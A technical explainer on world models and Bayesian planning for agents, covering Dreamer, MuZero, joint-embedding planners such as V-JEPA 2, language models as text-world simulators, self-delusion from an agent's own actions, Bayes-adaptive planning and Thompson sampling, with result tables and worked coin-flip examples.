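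- It updates the memory, using the previous memory, latent variable and action.
- It predicts z from the memory alone, which gives a distribution p(z | h).
- It receives an observation x, and an encoder network revises the prediction to q(z | h, x).

Predicting z and then revising it corresponds to the two halves of the belief-state update for a POMDP. The networks learn by minimising a variational objective, which in its basic form is

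E[−log₂ p(x | h, z)] + KL(q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)), with z drawn from q

The first term is large if the network can't reconstruct the observation from the latent state, and the second is large if the observation greatly changes the estimate of that state. For a single step, the sum equals the log loss on the observation plus the KL divergence between q and the exact posterior.

For example, let z be a coin's probability of heads, either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal prior probability, and suppose a flip lands heads. The log loss is 1 bit, and the exact posterior probability of the 0.8 coin is 0.8. If an encoder outputs 0.7 instead, the first term is 0.922 bits and the second is 0.119, for a total of 1.041. The encoder can remove the extra 0.041 bits only by moving to 0.8, so training pushes it towards the Bayesian answer.

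To learn behaviour, Dreamer starts from states the agent has visited in the real environment and runs the model forward for about 15 steps. It draws z from p because there are no observations in an imagined future. An actor network chooses the actions, and a critic network estimates the return beyond the last step. The actor then learns to favour actions with higher estimated returns. When DreamerV3, the third version, acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the actor without search. All its planning happens during training, much as amortised inference does most of its computation in advance.

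Dreamer approximates Bayesian inference about the current state but not about the dynamics, for which it learns a single set of weights with no measure of their uncertainty. DreamerV3 also changes the weight of the KL term and leaves the term out once it falls below a threshold, so q, the approximate distribution over states, no longer tends exactly towards the posterior.

DreamerV3 (*Nature*, 2025) learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Its successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), learned to obtain diamonds entirely from recorded play. This is a harder test of the model, because an agent that can't try its plans in the game during training can't discover where the model is wrong.

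The dynamics model in DreamerV3 is not especially accurate over long rollouts. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained it separately on randomly collected episodes, gave it 10 true steps, and had it predict the next 90. They did the same with a transformer, a diffusion model (which generates predictions by removing noise) and a neural ODE (which learns rates of change). The table gives mean squared errors, which can be compared only within a row.

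| Task | DreamerV3's model | Transformer | Diffusion | Neural ODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning object | 341.6 | 64.1 | 2.32 | 0.63 |
| Circular motion | 0.823 | 0.978 | 0.018 | 0.0012 |
| Maze | 2.76 | 1.75 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Boxing (Atari game) | 994 | 820 | 670 | 1,449 |

Li and colleagues found that DreamerV3's model had the largest or second-largest error on every task they reported, but they did not test planning. DreamerV3's agents imagine only about 15 steps at a time and use the critic to estimate rewards beyond that, so they can behave well even when the model's 90-step predictions are poor.

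### MuZero: search over predicted values

MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, searches when it acts. One of its networks turns recent observations into a latent state. Another predicts the next latent state and a reward from a latent state and an action. A third outputs the state's value and a policy, which gives each action a probability.

During training, MuZero runs its model forward for five steps along recorded games and trains the networks to predict the rewards, the later returns and the action probabilities its search produced. The loss doesn't require the latent state to reconstruct the observation, so the model can omit anything that doesn't affect rewards, values or policies, as the principle of value equivalence allows.

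To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures. Each simulation starts at the current state and moves down the tree until it reaches an action it hasn't tried. It then uses the model to add the resulting state, and updates the averages along the path with that state's value. At each state s on the way down, it picks the action a with the highest

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

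Here Q is the average value found so far, P is the policy's probability for the action, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N(s) is the total for all actions, and c is a weight that changes slowly during the search. Suppose c is 1 and actions A and B each have a policy probability of 0.5. The search has tried A 12 times, with an average value of 0.6, and B 3 times, with an average value of 0.5. A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.98, so the search next tries B, the less explored action. When the search ends, the agent favours the actions that the search tried most, and the policy network learns to propose them.

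MuZero is not Bayesian in any direct sense. The original version predicts one next latent state for each action, keeps no distribution over hidden states, and does not predict observations. Its latent state can still store evidence, such as the number of heads in a series of coin flips, if this helps predict rewards.

MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, even though it planned with a learned model and AlphaZero's search used the rules of each game. It also set a record on a standard benchmark of 57 Atari games. Zidan and colleagues describe its performance as superhuman in several domains.

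### Joint-embedding models: matching a goal image

Dreamer and MuZero learn from rewards, which many robot tasks don't supply. A third approach describes the goal with an image instead. An encoder turns the current image and the goal image into lists of features, z₁ and z_g, and a predictor F forecasts the features that will follow a sequence of actions. These are called joint-embedding models because they compare predictions with outcomes in the encoder's feature space and never have to reconstruct pixels. As *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) sets out, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

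‖F(a₁, …, a_h; z₁) − z_g‖

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and desired features.

Agents usually search for a plan with the cross-entropy method. The agent draws several hundred random action sequences, predicts where each leads, and keeps the best few. It then draws new sequences that resemble those, and repeats the process several times. The agent carries out the first part of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again, a cycle called model predictive control.

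V-JEPA 2, from Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta (2025), is the best-known example. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Its action-conditioned version, V-JEPA 2-AC, then learned from about 62 hours of robot recordings. Given images of intermediate goals, it could pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

Little in this procedure is Bayesian. The model predicts a single list of features for each action sequence, and its only belief state is the information in the last few frames. If a coin could land either way, a predictor that minimises squared error would output the average of the features for heads and tails, which may not correspond to any real image.

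The search also fixes each candidate sequence in advance, so it undervalues information. For example, a planner that compares only fixed lists of guesses would refuse to pay 6 to play the game of guessing ten flips of an unknown coin, because it would leave out the gain from adapting its guesses to earlier flips.

### A more accurate model that planned worse

A joint-embedding model could predict perfectly without learning anything useful by giving every image the same features. LeWorldModel, a small model with 18 million parameters, prevents this by penalising features that aren't spread out like a Gaussian distribution. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tried to reproduce LeWorldModel's results on its simplest task, in which a point moves between two rooms through a door.

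Singh compared three versions of the network: one from an early attempt that prepared the training data incorrectly, the original authors' released version, and one from Singh's corrected training. The goal was the agent's position either 25 or 100 frames later in a recorded episode. One-step error is relative to assuming that nothing moves, and lower is better.

| Version | One-step error | Goal 25 frames ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 ahead, 50 steps | Goal 100 ahead, 150 steps |
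|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early attempt | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original authors' | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | n/a | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Versions with lower one-step error succeeded more often at the nearer goals, but the least accurate version did best by a wide margin at the distant ones. With 50 steps allowed, the other two finished an average of 122.5 and 116.6 units from the distant goals. Random actions finished closer on average (111.1) but reached the goal less often. The two more accurate versions tended to overshoot, so allowing more time barely helped them.

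The planner's horizon probably explains part of this. It plans five blocks of five actions, so its rollouts can reach a goal 25 frames ahead but stop far short of one 100 frames ahead. Accuracy within the rollout is then weak evidence of how well the agent will do over the remaining frames. The horizon doesn't explain why the more accurate versions did worse. Singh suggests, without testing it, that a sharper model may lead the search to choose the largest possible movements. The number of input frames could also explain the result, since the least accurate version received one frame at a time and the other two received three.

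These results come from one training run per version and 50 episodes per test. Singh's work shows that such findings can be fragile. In an experiment with a design fixed in advance, an early version of the network reached goals in the same room 39 percentage points more often than equally distant goals in the other room. With the corrected version, the difference was −6 points and not statistically significant.

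The test settings matter just as much. The original paper's appendix and its published code specify different goal distances and time limits, and the paper's own network scores 14% with the appendix's settings and 84% with the code's. The episodes long enough to supply a goal 100 frames ahead are also an unusual sample, because they are the ones in which the program that collected the data ran out of time. It had solved only 91 of these 6,056 episodes.

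### Goals beyond the end of the rollout

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how distant a goal can be before a planner loses its way. They added small predictors to five pretrained image and video encoders and tested them on simulated robot-arm tasks. At points along an expert's successful run, they compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random alternatives. The score for each was the smallest distance between any of the five predicted states and the target:

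J = min over k ≤ 5 of [1 − cos(ẑₖ, z_target)]

where ẑₖ is the predicted state after k steps and cos measures how closely two lists of features point in the same direction. They counted a target as within range if, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's.

The planning range was between five and ten steps, depending on the encoder, but the expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks. A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but did not extend the range. Training on five-step rollouts instead of single steps increased the range from five to ten steps for one encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, and longer training rollouts did not increase it further. Simulating all the way to the target extended the range to at least 20 steps.

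Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. With five-step rollouts, success was 92% for targets five steps away and only 41% for targets twenty steps away. The learned model reached 40% at twenty steps, so perfect predictions would have added one percentage point at that distance.

The weakness is using distance to score an unfinished plan. A gripper may have to move away from the final position to pick up an object, which makes the score worse before it gets better. Good and bad candidate plans also get similar scores if none comes near the target within five steps.

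The next table shows what helped when the planner controlled the simulated arm, using V-JEPA 2.1 on 16 tasks.

| Rollout | New observations | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | no | final goal | 23% |
| 5 steps | yes | final goal | 30% |
| 30 steps | no | final goal | 36% |
| 30 steps, same computation as for 5 | yes | final goal | 47% |
| 30 steps, six times the computation | yes | final goal | 52% |
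| 5 steps | yes | subgoals 5 steps ahead | 76% |

New observations helped only a little when the rollouts were too short to reach the goal. Nearby subgoals helped most, but they came from an expert's run of the same episode, which an agent facing a new task would not have. Training the model also mattered. In an earlier comparison, an untrained predictor with the same kind of subgoals succeeded less than 1% of the time.

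Longer rollouts improved these plans despite accumulating more error. Janner and colleagues recommended short rollouts, but their agents had learned to estimate the return beyond the rollout's last step, as Dreamer's critic and MuZero's value network do. Distance in feature space is a much poorer estimate of how much of the task remains. Alrasheed and colleagues conclude that short rollouts need either nearby targets or a score that measures progress towards the goal.

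### Planning on two time scales

An agent can also generate its own subgoals. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* adds a second model that predicts further ahead at each step. During training, a network compresses the series of actions between two moments into a short code called a macro-action. The second model learns to predict the later state from the earlier state and the macro-action. For the robot arm, a macro-action has only four numbers.

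To plan, the agent first searches for a few macro-actions that lead to the goal image. The first state predicted along this path becomes the subgoal, and the agent uses the ordinary model to search for detailed actions that reach it. Both models use the same features, so the predicted state can serve directly as the target for the detailed search. The agent replans at both levels as new observations arrive.

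Long jumps also reduce accumulated error. Predicting two seconds ahead takes the ordinary model up to 16 steps, each starting from the previous step's output, but takes the long-range model only one. The ordinary model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the long-range model was more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds.

The researchers tested the method on a real robot arm, using about 130 hours of robot recordings as training data. They compared it with three vision-language-action models, which choose actions from images and an instruction or goal without simulating the results. Each figure for the cup and the box comes from 50 attempts.

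| Method | Place cup | Place box | Open or close drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC, one level | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, two levels | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Octo (acts directly) | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| π0-FAST-DROID (acts directly) | 52% | 18% | not tested |
| π0.5-DROID (acts directly) | 68% | 36% | not tested |

The one-level planner had only the final image as its goal, without the intermediate images used in the original V-JEPA 2 demonstrations, and it never placed an object. Picking up a cup requires a detour that a distance score penalises. Two-level planning succeeded most of the time, but on the cup it beat π0.5-DROID by only one success in 50. The comparison with the two π models is also rough, because they received instructions in words and had trained on about 77 times as much data.

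In simulation, planning at two levels helped most on long tasks. The table covers Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, and mazes with layouts that were not in the training data. HIQL, which chooses actions directly instead of planning, was the strongest of the three learned policies compared.

| Task and distance | One-level planning | Two-level planning | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
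| Push-T, 25 steps | 84% | 89% | 55% |
| Push-T, 50 steps | 55% | 78% | 30% |
| Push-T, 75 steps | 17% | 61% | 20% |
| Maze, 5–8 squares | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Maze, 9–12 squares | 84% | 95% | 73% |
| Maze, 13–16 squares | 44% | 83% | 48% |

In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the HIQL policy did slightly better than one-level planning on the longest maze routes and the longest Push-T tasks, although the paper claims that both one-level and two-level planning beat the policies in the mazes. Planning with a learned model therefore beat acting directly on the shorter tasks, but it needed the second level to do so on the longest ones.

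When the long-range planner had to search over full lists of detailed actions instead of compressed ones, its success on the longest maze routes dropped from 83% to 37%. Two-level planning needed as little as a third of the computation of one-level planning. Most of its failures on the robot came from misjudged depth or near misses, which suggests that the subgoals sometimes lack the detail needed for precise movements.

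### Predicting a whole trajectory at once

Another way to limit accumulated error is to stop feeding predictions back into the model. A deterministic rollout depends only on the starting point and the actions, so a network can in principle learn to predict every future state directly from these. *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for ten steps at a time, with five actions per step. The network builds one internal representation for each future step, using only the actions up to that step. Later representations can use earlier ones, but the network never takes a finished prediction as input within the ten steps.

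They compared this with the original step-by-step LeWorldModel on four tasks, using the same encoder for both. The error below is the mean squared error over 15 steps, and success means being at the goal after taking 50 actions without new observations.

| Task | Error, step by step | Error, all at once | Success, step by step | Success, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cube | 0.046 | 0.027 | 29% | 39% |
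| Push-T | 0.185 | 0.095 | 28% | 29% |
| Two rooms | 0.271 | 0.116 | 50% | 55% |
| Reaching with a simulated arm | 0.027 | 0.001 | 64% | 97% |

The new model also made planning 3.3 times faster, taking about 0.37 seconds per plan instead of 1.24. On Push-T, the error fell by almost half, but success rose by less than two percentage points. In a separate test on the same task, replanning every five actions gave a 49% success rate, so new observations seem to have helped more than the better predictions did. New observations made no difference in the two-room task.

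These results use the cross-entropy method, and a model that works well with one planner can work poorly with another. With GRASP, a planner that adjusts the actions and the intermediate states together, the more accurate model did worse on the reaching task. The agent touched the goal at some point in 39% of episodes with that model, compared with 81% with the step-by-step model.

### Choosing among a policy's proposals

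An agent can also use a world model to choose among actions that a policy proposes. Alrasheed and colleagues had a vision-language-action model called π0 propose eight action sequences at each step. The world model predicted the result of each sequence, and the robot carried out the first step of the one whose predicted result was closest to the target. Average success on the 16 simulated tasks rose from 65% to 77%, and the success rate didn't fall on any task.

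The world model evaluated these proposals well, achieving 82% of the perfect simulator's gain on seven tasks with room for improvement. An untrained predictor made the policy worse. However, the combined system had another advantage over the policy alone, because it compared each predicted result with a subgoal from an expert's run.

On variations of familiar tasks, success rose from 25% to 49%. On tasks with new objects or movements, it stayed near zero with and without the world model, because choosing among proposals can't help if they are all bad. A small set of sensible proposals makes the search much easier. The planner that worked alone scored hundreds of candidates at each step, while the combined system gained nothing from considering more than 16.

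### Language models as simulators of text worlds

A language model can serve as the simulator for an agent that works in text. It reads the history and a list of planned actions, then predicts what the agent will observe. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ScienceWorld (simulated science tasks), Jericho (text adventure games) and CEO-Bench (running a simulated company).

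The paper's own method first writes a text summary of the current situation, which acts as a rough belief state. The language model then lists the changes that each planned action would cause, all in one pass, and a short program applies them to the summary, leaving other facts unchanged. Training rewards accurate predictions at each intermediate step as well as at the end.

The table gives scores for ScienceWorld, where 100 means that the predicted observation contains all the right facts and no others. The predictions in every column are for the same observations, but they start from an earlier point in each successive column.

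| Method | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no extra training | 82.1 | 79.2 | 68.2 |
| Trained model, step by step | 94.5 | 84.7 | 73.7 |
| Trained model, straight to the last step | 97.0 | 91.2 | 79.6 |
| Trained model, list of changes | 96.4 | 92.5 | 89.4 |

The results in the adventure games were more mixed. The step-by-step model's average error in predicting the game's score was 0.2 points after one step and 4.7 after 20. The method that lists changes had a larger error after one step, 1.3 points, but a smaller one after 20, 2.2 points. None of the methods came close to reproducing the games' text word for word.

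High scores can also come from predicting that little will change. In CEO-Bench, GPT-5.2 scored 92.7 when predicting one step ahead, but repeating the last observation scored 90.1. Ten steps ahead, the scores were 69.5 for GPT-5.2, 59.2 for repetition and 81.7 for the list of changes.

Wang and colleagues tested whether predictions respond correctly to planned actions by continuing a single company history in three ways, including aggressive growth and cost cutting. They checked whether each prediction was closer to the outcome of its own actions than to the other two outcomes, and compared the results with those of a forecaster that didn't know the actions. Only the method that lists changes did better than this forecaster. The models that predicted straight from the history did worse, even though their average accuracy looked respectable, so a planner using them could easily have chosen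 the wrong strategy.

Wang and colleagues also inserted a false fact into the summary, an unexplained loss of $5,000 per week. Scores fell by 11.1 points on average for a step-by-step model that used the same kind of summary, but by only 1.7 for the full method. They did not test whether better predictions led to better decisions.

In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu et al., 2025), a language model navigated websites by describing what each possible click would do, scoring the imagined results, and choosing the best. This worked better than choosing a click directly. It was also competitive with a search that tries the clicks on real pages, and four to five times more efficient. Imagining the clicks also lets an agent consider a purchase without making it.

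A language model can also write the simulator as a program. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave a language model the rules and some example play of ten games and had it write code for each. A tree search similar to MuZero's then chose moves, using the code as its model. For games with hidden information, such as an opponent's cards, the language model also wrote a function that guesses the hidden state from what the player has seen, which gives the search an approximate belief state. In nine of the ten games, this agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its moves directly.

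Code applies the same rules at every step, so long rollouts don't drift the way a network's predictions do. But a mistake in the code also persists, and a search may find plans that exploit it. The method also requires that a program can express the environment's rules, which is easier for a card game than for a physical setting like a kitchen.

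## What changes when the model must learn from the agent's own actions?

An agent that learns from its own actions must treat them differently from observations, because an action it chose without knowing a fact is not evidence about that fact. It also has to decide which evidence to collect, so a mistaken belief can keep it from gathering the data that would correct it. Exact Bayesian planning handles both problems, and approximations to it work well on small tasks. General-purpose language models do poorly at choosing informative actions, even when their output includes a stated intention to explore.

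### An action is not an observation

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box that holds it. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

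The model predicts the expert perfectly. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once it sees the expert's choice, it correctly forecasts a prize. Now suppose that an agent uses the model to act. It picks box 1 at random and adds this choice to the history. In the records, the expert opened box 1 only when it held the prize, so Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in box 1 | opened box 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

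The model now assigns probability 1 to a prize, although the true probability is 1/2. It would have done the same if the agent had chosen box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. More records would not fix it, because the forecast is already right for the expert's choices and is wrong only for the agent's.

The repair is to treat the agent's action as an intervention, written do(a). The expert's choice depended on the latent variable θ, the location of the prize, but the agent's choice does not. The update should therefore leave out the probability of the action:

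Observed action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

Intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

With the second formula, the agent still assigns box 1 a probability of 1/2 after choosing it, and learns where the prize is only by looking inside. The belief-state update for a POMDP already has this form, because the action only selects which transition probabilities apply. The danger arises when a single sequence model learns to predict both actions and observations.

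Self-delusion can persist even when the agent gets feedback. In a second example, an expert plays a machine with five arms. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. If an agent mistakes its own pull for the expert's, it multiplies the odds that this arm is the best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the arm then doesn't pay, the agent divides those odds by only 0.75/0.25 = 3, so a pull that earns nothing still doubles them. In two of three sample runs of 20 pulls, agents that made this mistake settled on a wrong arm, and one of them pulled the same wrong arm 19 times. In three runs with the correct update, the agents tried more arms at first and then mostly pulled the best one.

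A language model's own words are actions in this sense. People's statements are evidence of what they know, so a model trained on their text learns to treat a confident statement as a sign that it is true. The model may treat its own earlier statements the same way. Ortega and colleagues expect this to do little harm when the rest of the text makes the facts clear, but more when it is ambiguous.

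They also describe a training method that avoids the problem. The network predicts the expert's next action, samples its own action from that prediction, and adds it to the history. The expert then reveals what it would have done, and the loss scores the network's prediction against that action. Since the actions in the history carry no hidden knowledge, the network learns to draw conclusions only from their results.

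This method needs an expert who can respond to whatever the agent does. If the agent has only recordings and chooses a different action from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that starts with the agent's action may come from a world where the prize is elsewhere. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem, which more data cannot solve without assumptions about what the expert knew. World models trained on recorded behaviour have the same weakness. In the expert's records, every opened box contains a prize, so a planner would expect a prize in either box. Records of random choices don't mislead in this way, which is another advantage of the random training data that gave better models of Manhattan and Othello.

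### What a coin flip is worth

Suppose an agent can bet once on a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, each equally likely. It wins 1 if it calls the flip correctly and loses 1 if it doesn't. If it bets immediately, it wins 0 on average. If it watches one flip first, the probability it assigns to the next flip landing on the same side rises from 0.5 to 0.68, and betting on that side wins 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 on average. Watching the flip earns nothing itself, so its value comes entirely from improving the bet.

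| Flips watched first | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.475 |
| 5 | 0.530 |
| bias known | 0.6 |

Seeing the second flip doesn't improve the agent's bet. If it matches the first, the agent bets the same way as before, and if it differs, the forecast returns to 0.5 and both bets are equally good. The second flip helps only if the agent can also watch a third.

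Planning when to gather information is therefore hard. Suppose watching a flip reduces the reward by 0.05. A planner that looks one flip ahead will watch the first flip and stop, because the second has no value by itself. Its average reward is 0.31. The best policy is to keep watching until one side leads by two, which takes 2.94 flips on average and gives an average reward of 0.38. To find this policy, the planner has to compute the beliefs it might hold several flips ahead.

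### Planning over future beliefs

Bayes-adaptive planning makes the agent's knowledge part of the state. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, pair the state of the world, s, with the history h of everything the agent has seen and done. If θ stands for the unknown rules of the environment, the probability of the next state is

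P⁺(s′ | s, h, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, θ) P(θ | h)

After each step, the agent adds the action and the new state to the history, which changes the posterior over θ. A plan in this enlarged problem therefore accounts for what the agent will learn along the way. The plan that is optimal under the agent's prior explores only as far as exploring raises the expected return within the horizon. Finding this plan exactly is feasible only for very small problems.

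AIXI plans in this way with a prior over all computable environments. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built a practical version, MC-AIXI-CTW. It replaces the mixture over all programs with context-tree weighting, which averages over models that predict each bit from a limited number of recent bits. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) gives the calculation for a node n of the tree, which stands for one recent context:

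P(n) = ½ P_count(n) + ½ P(n0) P(n1)

The first term predicts the bits seen in this context from the counts of zeros and ones. The second splits the context in two according to one earlier bit and applies the same formula to each part. At the maximum depth, the formula uses only the counts. The result is an exact Bayesian mixture over a very large number of trees, with higher prior weight on smaller ones. Updating it takes time proportional to the maximum depth.

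MC-AIXI-CTW plans with a tree search like MuZero's. It updates the mixture with each simulated observation and reverses these updates when the simulation ends. The search can therefore recommend an action because of the information it would provide. In one test problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Listening gives a reward of −1 and correctly indicates which door hides the tiger 85% of the time. Opening the door to the gold gives 10, and opening the door to the tiger gives −100. After the agent listens once, opening the door more likely to hide the gold gives an average reward of −6.5. After two results that agree, the average is 6.7.

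Veness and colleagues found that their agent came close to optimal play on this and seven other small problems without being given the rules. To do so on the tiger problem, it needed about 25,000 steps of experience and 25,000 simulations per move, which took 10.6 seconds each move. In a version of Pac-Man that showed only the agent's surroundings, it learned to find food and avoid ghosts but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

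The agent's searches looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead, too few for many benefits of exploring to appear. Veness and colleagues therefore supplemented Bayesian planning by having the agent act at random while it learned, at least 90% of the time at first. They list the amount of computation that full Bayesian exploration requires as one of the method's two main limits. The other is its class of models, which they consider unsuitable for real images or sound.

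Guez and colleagues reduced the computation the search needs by removing Bayes' rule from the simulations. Their method, BAMCP, draws one complete set of rules from the posterior at the start of each simulation and keeps it to the end. Suppose 1,000 simulations each draw one of the two coins. About 500 begin with heads, and about 400 of these have the 0.8 coin. The simulations that continue from heads therefore contain the two coins in the correct proportions, 80 to 20, without the search calculating them. This works only if the search chooses its actions without using the rules it has drawn, as the proof restated in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows.

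With enough simulations, BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal policy. On a standard maze problem it collected an average reward of 965, compared with 671 for the best competitor given the same time limit. It also did best on two grid problems. But BAMCP needs a posterior it can sample from, and the agent must run the search at every step.

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) moves both burdens into training. The agent practises on many related tasks with different rules. A recurrent network reads the history and outputs an approximate posterior over a short list of numbers, m, that describes the current task. A second network learns to predict the whole episode, including the future, from m. The policy takes the current state and the approximate posterior as inputs, and learns by reinforcement to earn a high return over the whole time it spends learning a task. Dreamer's belief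 state covers the current state of the world, and VariBAD's also covers the world's unknown rules.

"VariBAD: A Very Good Method for Bayes-Adaptive Deep RL via Meta-Learning" compares strategies on a small grid with a hidden goal, in episodes of 15 steps. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible squares systematically, and from the second episode it does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. VariBAD reached that level in the third episode. It needs no planning when it acts, but it depends on the new task resembling its training tasks.

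### Acting on one sampled hypothesis

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, is a way to explore that takes less computation. The agent draws one hypothesis from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, updates the posterior, and draws again. It tries uncertain options because it sometimes draws a hypothesis in which they are the best. Ortega and colleagues show that the same rule follows when an agent imitates an expert and treats its own actions as interventions.

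An agent that uses posterior sampling doesn't have to plan over its future beliefs, but it also never gives up reward to gain information. In the coin bet, it draws one bias and acts as if that were the true one, so it has no reason to watch a flip before betting. It earns 0 on average, compared with 0.36 for an agent that watches one flip. On the grid of Zintgraf and colleagues, the posterior sampling agent repeatedly picked a possible goal and walked straight there, passing through squares it had already checked. It needed about six episodes to match the agent that knew the goal.

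Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a transformer can learn posterior sampling from prediction alone. For each training task, their "decision-pretrained transformer" receives a record of past actions and rewards and a current state, and has to predict the best action for that task. By the log-loss theorem, the ideal output is

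P(a | s, D) = Σ P(θ | D) π*(a | s, θ)

where π* is the best policy for task θ. This is the posterior probability that each action is the best one, so an agent that samples from it is doing posterior sampling in a single pass. After one head in the coin bet, for example, the network should output 0.8 for betting on heads.

The first experiments used machines with five arms, each with a random average reward between 0 and 1. Given a fixed record of past pulls, the network matched Thompson sampling and did better than picking the arm with the highest average so far. When it collected its own data, it explored about as well as standard exploration algorithms. When trained on tasks where the rewards followed a hidden linear pattern, it learned to use this pattern, even though the algorithm that had produced its training data did not.

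The equivalence with posterior sampling holds only if the network has learned the ideal forecast, and Lee and colleagues list three ways its situation may differ from training: the tasks may be new, the agent may visit different states, and the records now come from its own choices. The last difference could also bring back self-delusion. In the five-armed tasks, the training records came from arms picked without regard to their rewards, so the choices carried no information about them. If an expert had picked the arms, the network would have learned to treat choices as evidence about the rewards, and would then have wrongly treated its own choices the same way. Training also requires the best action for every task as a label. Someone who already knows the coin's bias would never pay to watch a flip, so the network would not learn to do so either.

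### Small errors that never go away

Small errors in a posterior matter more when the agent's choices determine its data. The usual measure is regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. With exact Thompson sampling on a multi-armed bandit, regret grows at most in proportion to √T over T steps under standard assumptions, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, prove that a constant error in the posterior, however small, can make regret grow in proportion to T, which means the agent keeps losing reward at a steady rate.

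They measure the error with the α-divergence between the exact posterior P and its approximation Q:

D(P, Q) = [1 − Σ P^α Q^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)]

As α approaches 1, this becomes KL(P ‖ Q), which penalises an approximation Q that gives too little probability to possibilities the exact posterior P allows. As α approaches 0, it becomes KL(Q ‖ P), which variational methods usually minimise and which penalises such omissions less.

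When α is above 0, the agent may explore too much. Suppose arm 1 is better, and the approximation always moves 0.7% of its probability to arm 2. KL(P ‖ Q) then stays below about 0.01 bits, but the agent keeps choosing arm 2 at least 0.7% of the time, however much evidence it collects.

The second failure, which can occur when α is below 1, is more serious. Suppose the agent's prior gives arm 2 a 99% chance of being better, but arm 1 is actually better. An approximation that rounds the 99% up to 100% has a KL(Q ‖ P) of only 0.0145 bits, but an agent using it always chooses arm 2. If arm 2's rewards give no information about which arm is better, the exact posterior stays at 99%, so the KL divergence stays at 0.0145 bits and the agent never discovers that arm 1 is better.

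The proposed remedy is to pick an arm at random with a probability that falls over time, but not too fast. If the probability at step t is 1/t, the agent makes about 7.5 random choices on average in its first 1,000 steps. Phan and colleagues prove that, when α is 0 or below, such a schedule brings the average loss per step to zero over time for common types of reward, even if the error is large. In simulations with 50 arms, random exploration improved both a variational method and an ensemble of five models. It can't fix the first failure, because that agent already has the evidence it needs and fails to act on it.

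Networks trained on log loss are closest to the case of α = 1, since their excess loss over exact Bayesian inference is KL(P ‖ Q). Forced exploration has no guarantee in that case, but the damage may be modest. Once the exact posterior puts all its probability on one arm being best, a decision-pretrained transformer within 0.01 bits of it still picks that arm at least 99.3% of the time. An approximation can also be accurate by several measures at once, since a small α-divergence for one value of α does not imply large ones for others (*Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, 2024).

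### How language models explore

Early tests of exploration by language models used simple multi-armed bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues reported in 2024 that the models of the time mostly failed to explore without help, such as a summary of past results prepared outside the model.

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five much newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5. The models chose batches of experiments from seven real datasets, with tasks such as improving a protein or finding the best conditions for a reaction. The paper compared them with Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts the result of each untested experiment and how uncertain that prediction is, and a fixed rule uses both to choose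 the next batch. The language models beat the best statistical method on two datasets, but no language-model setup decisively beat even the average statistical method across all seven.

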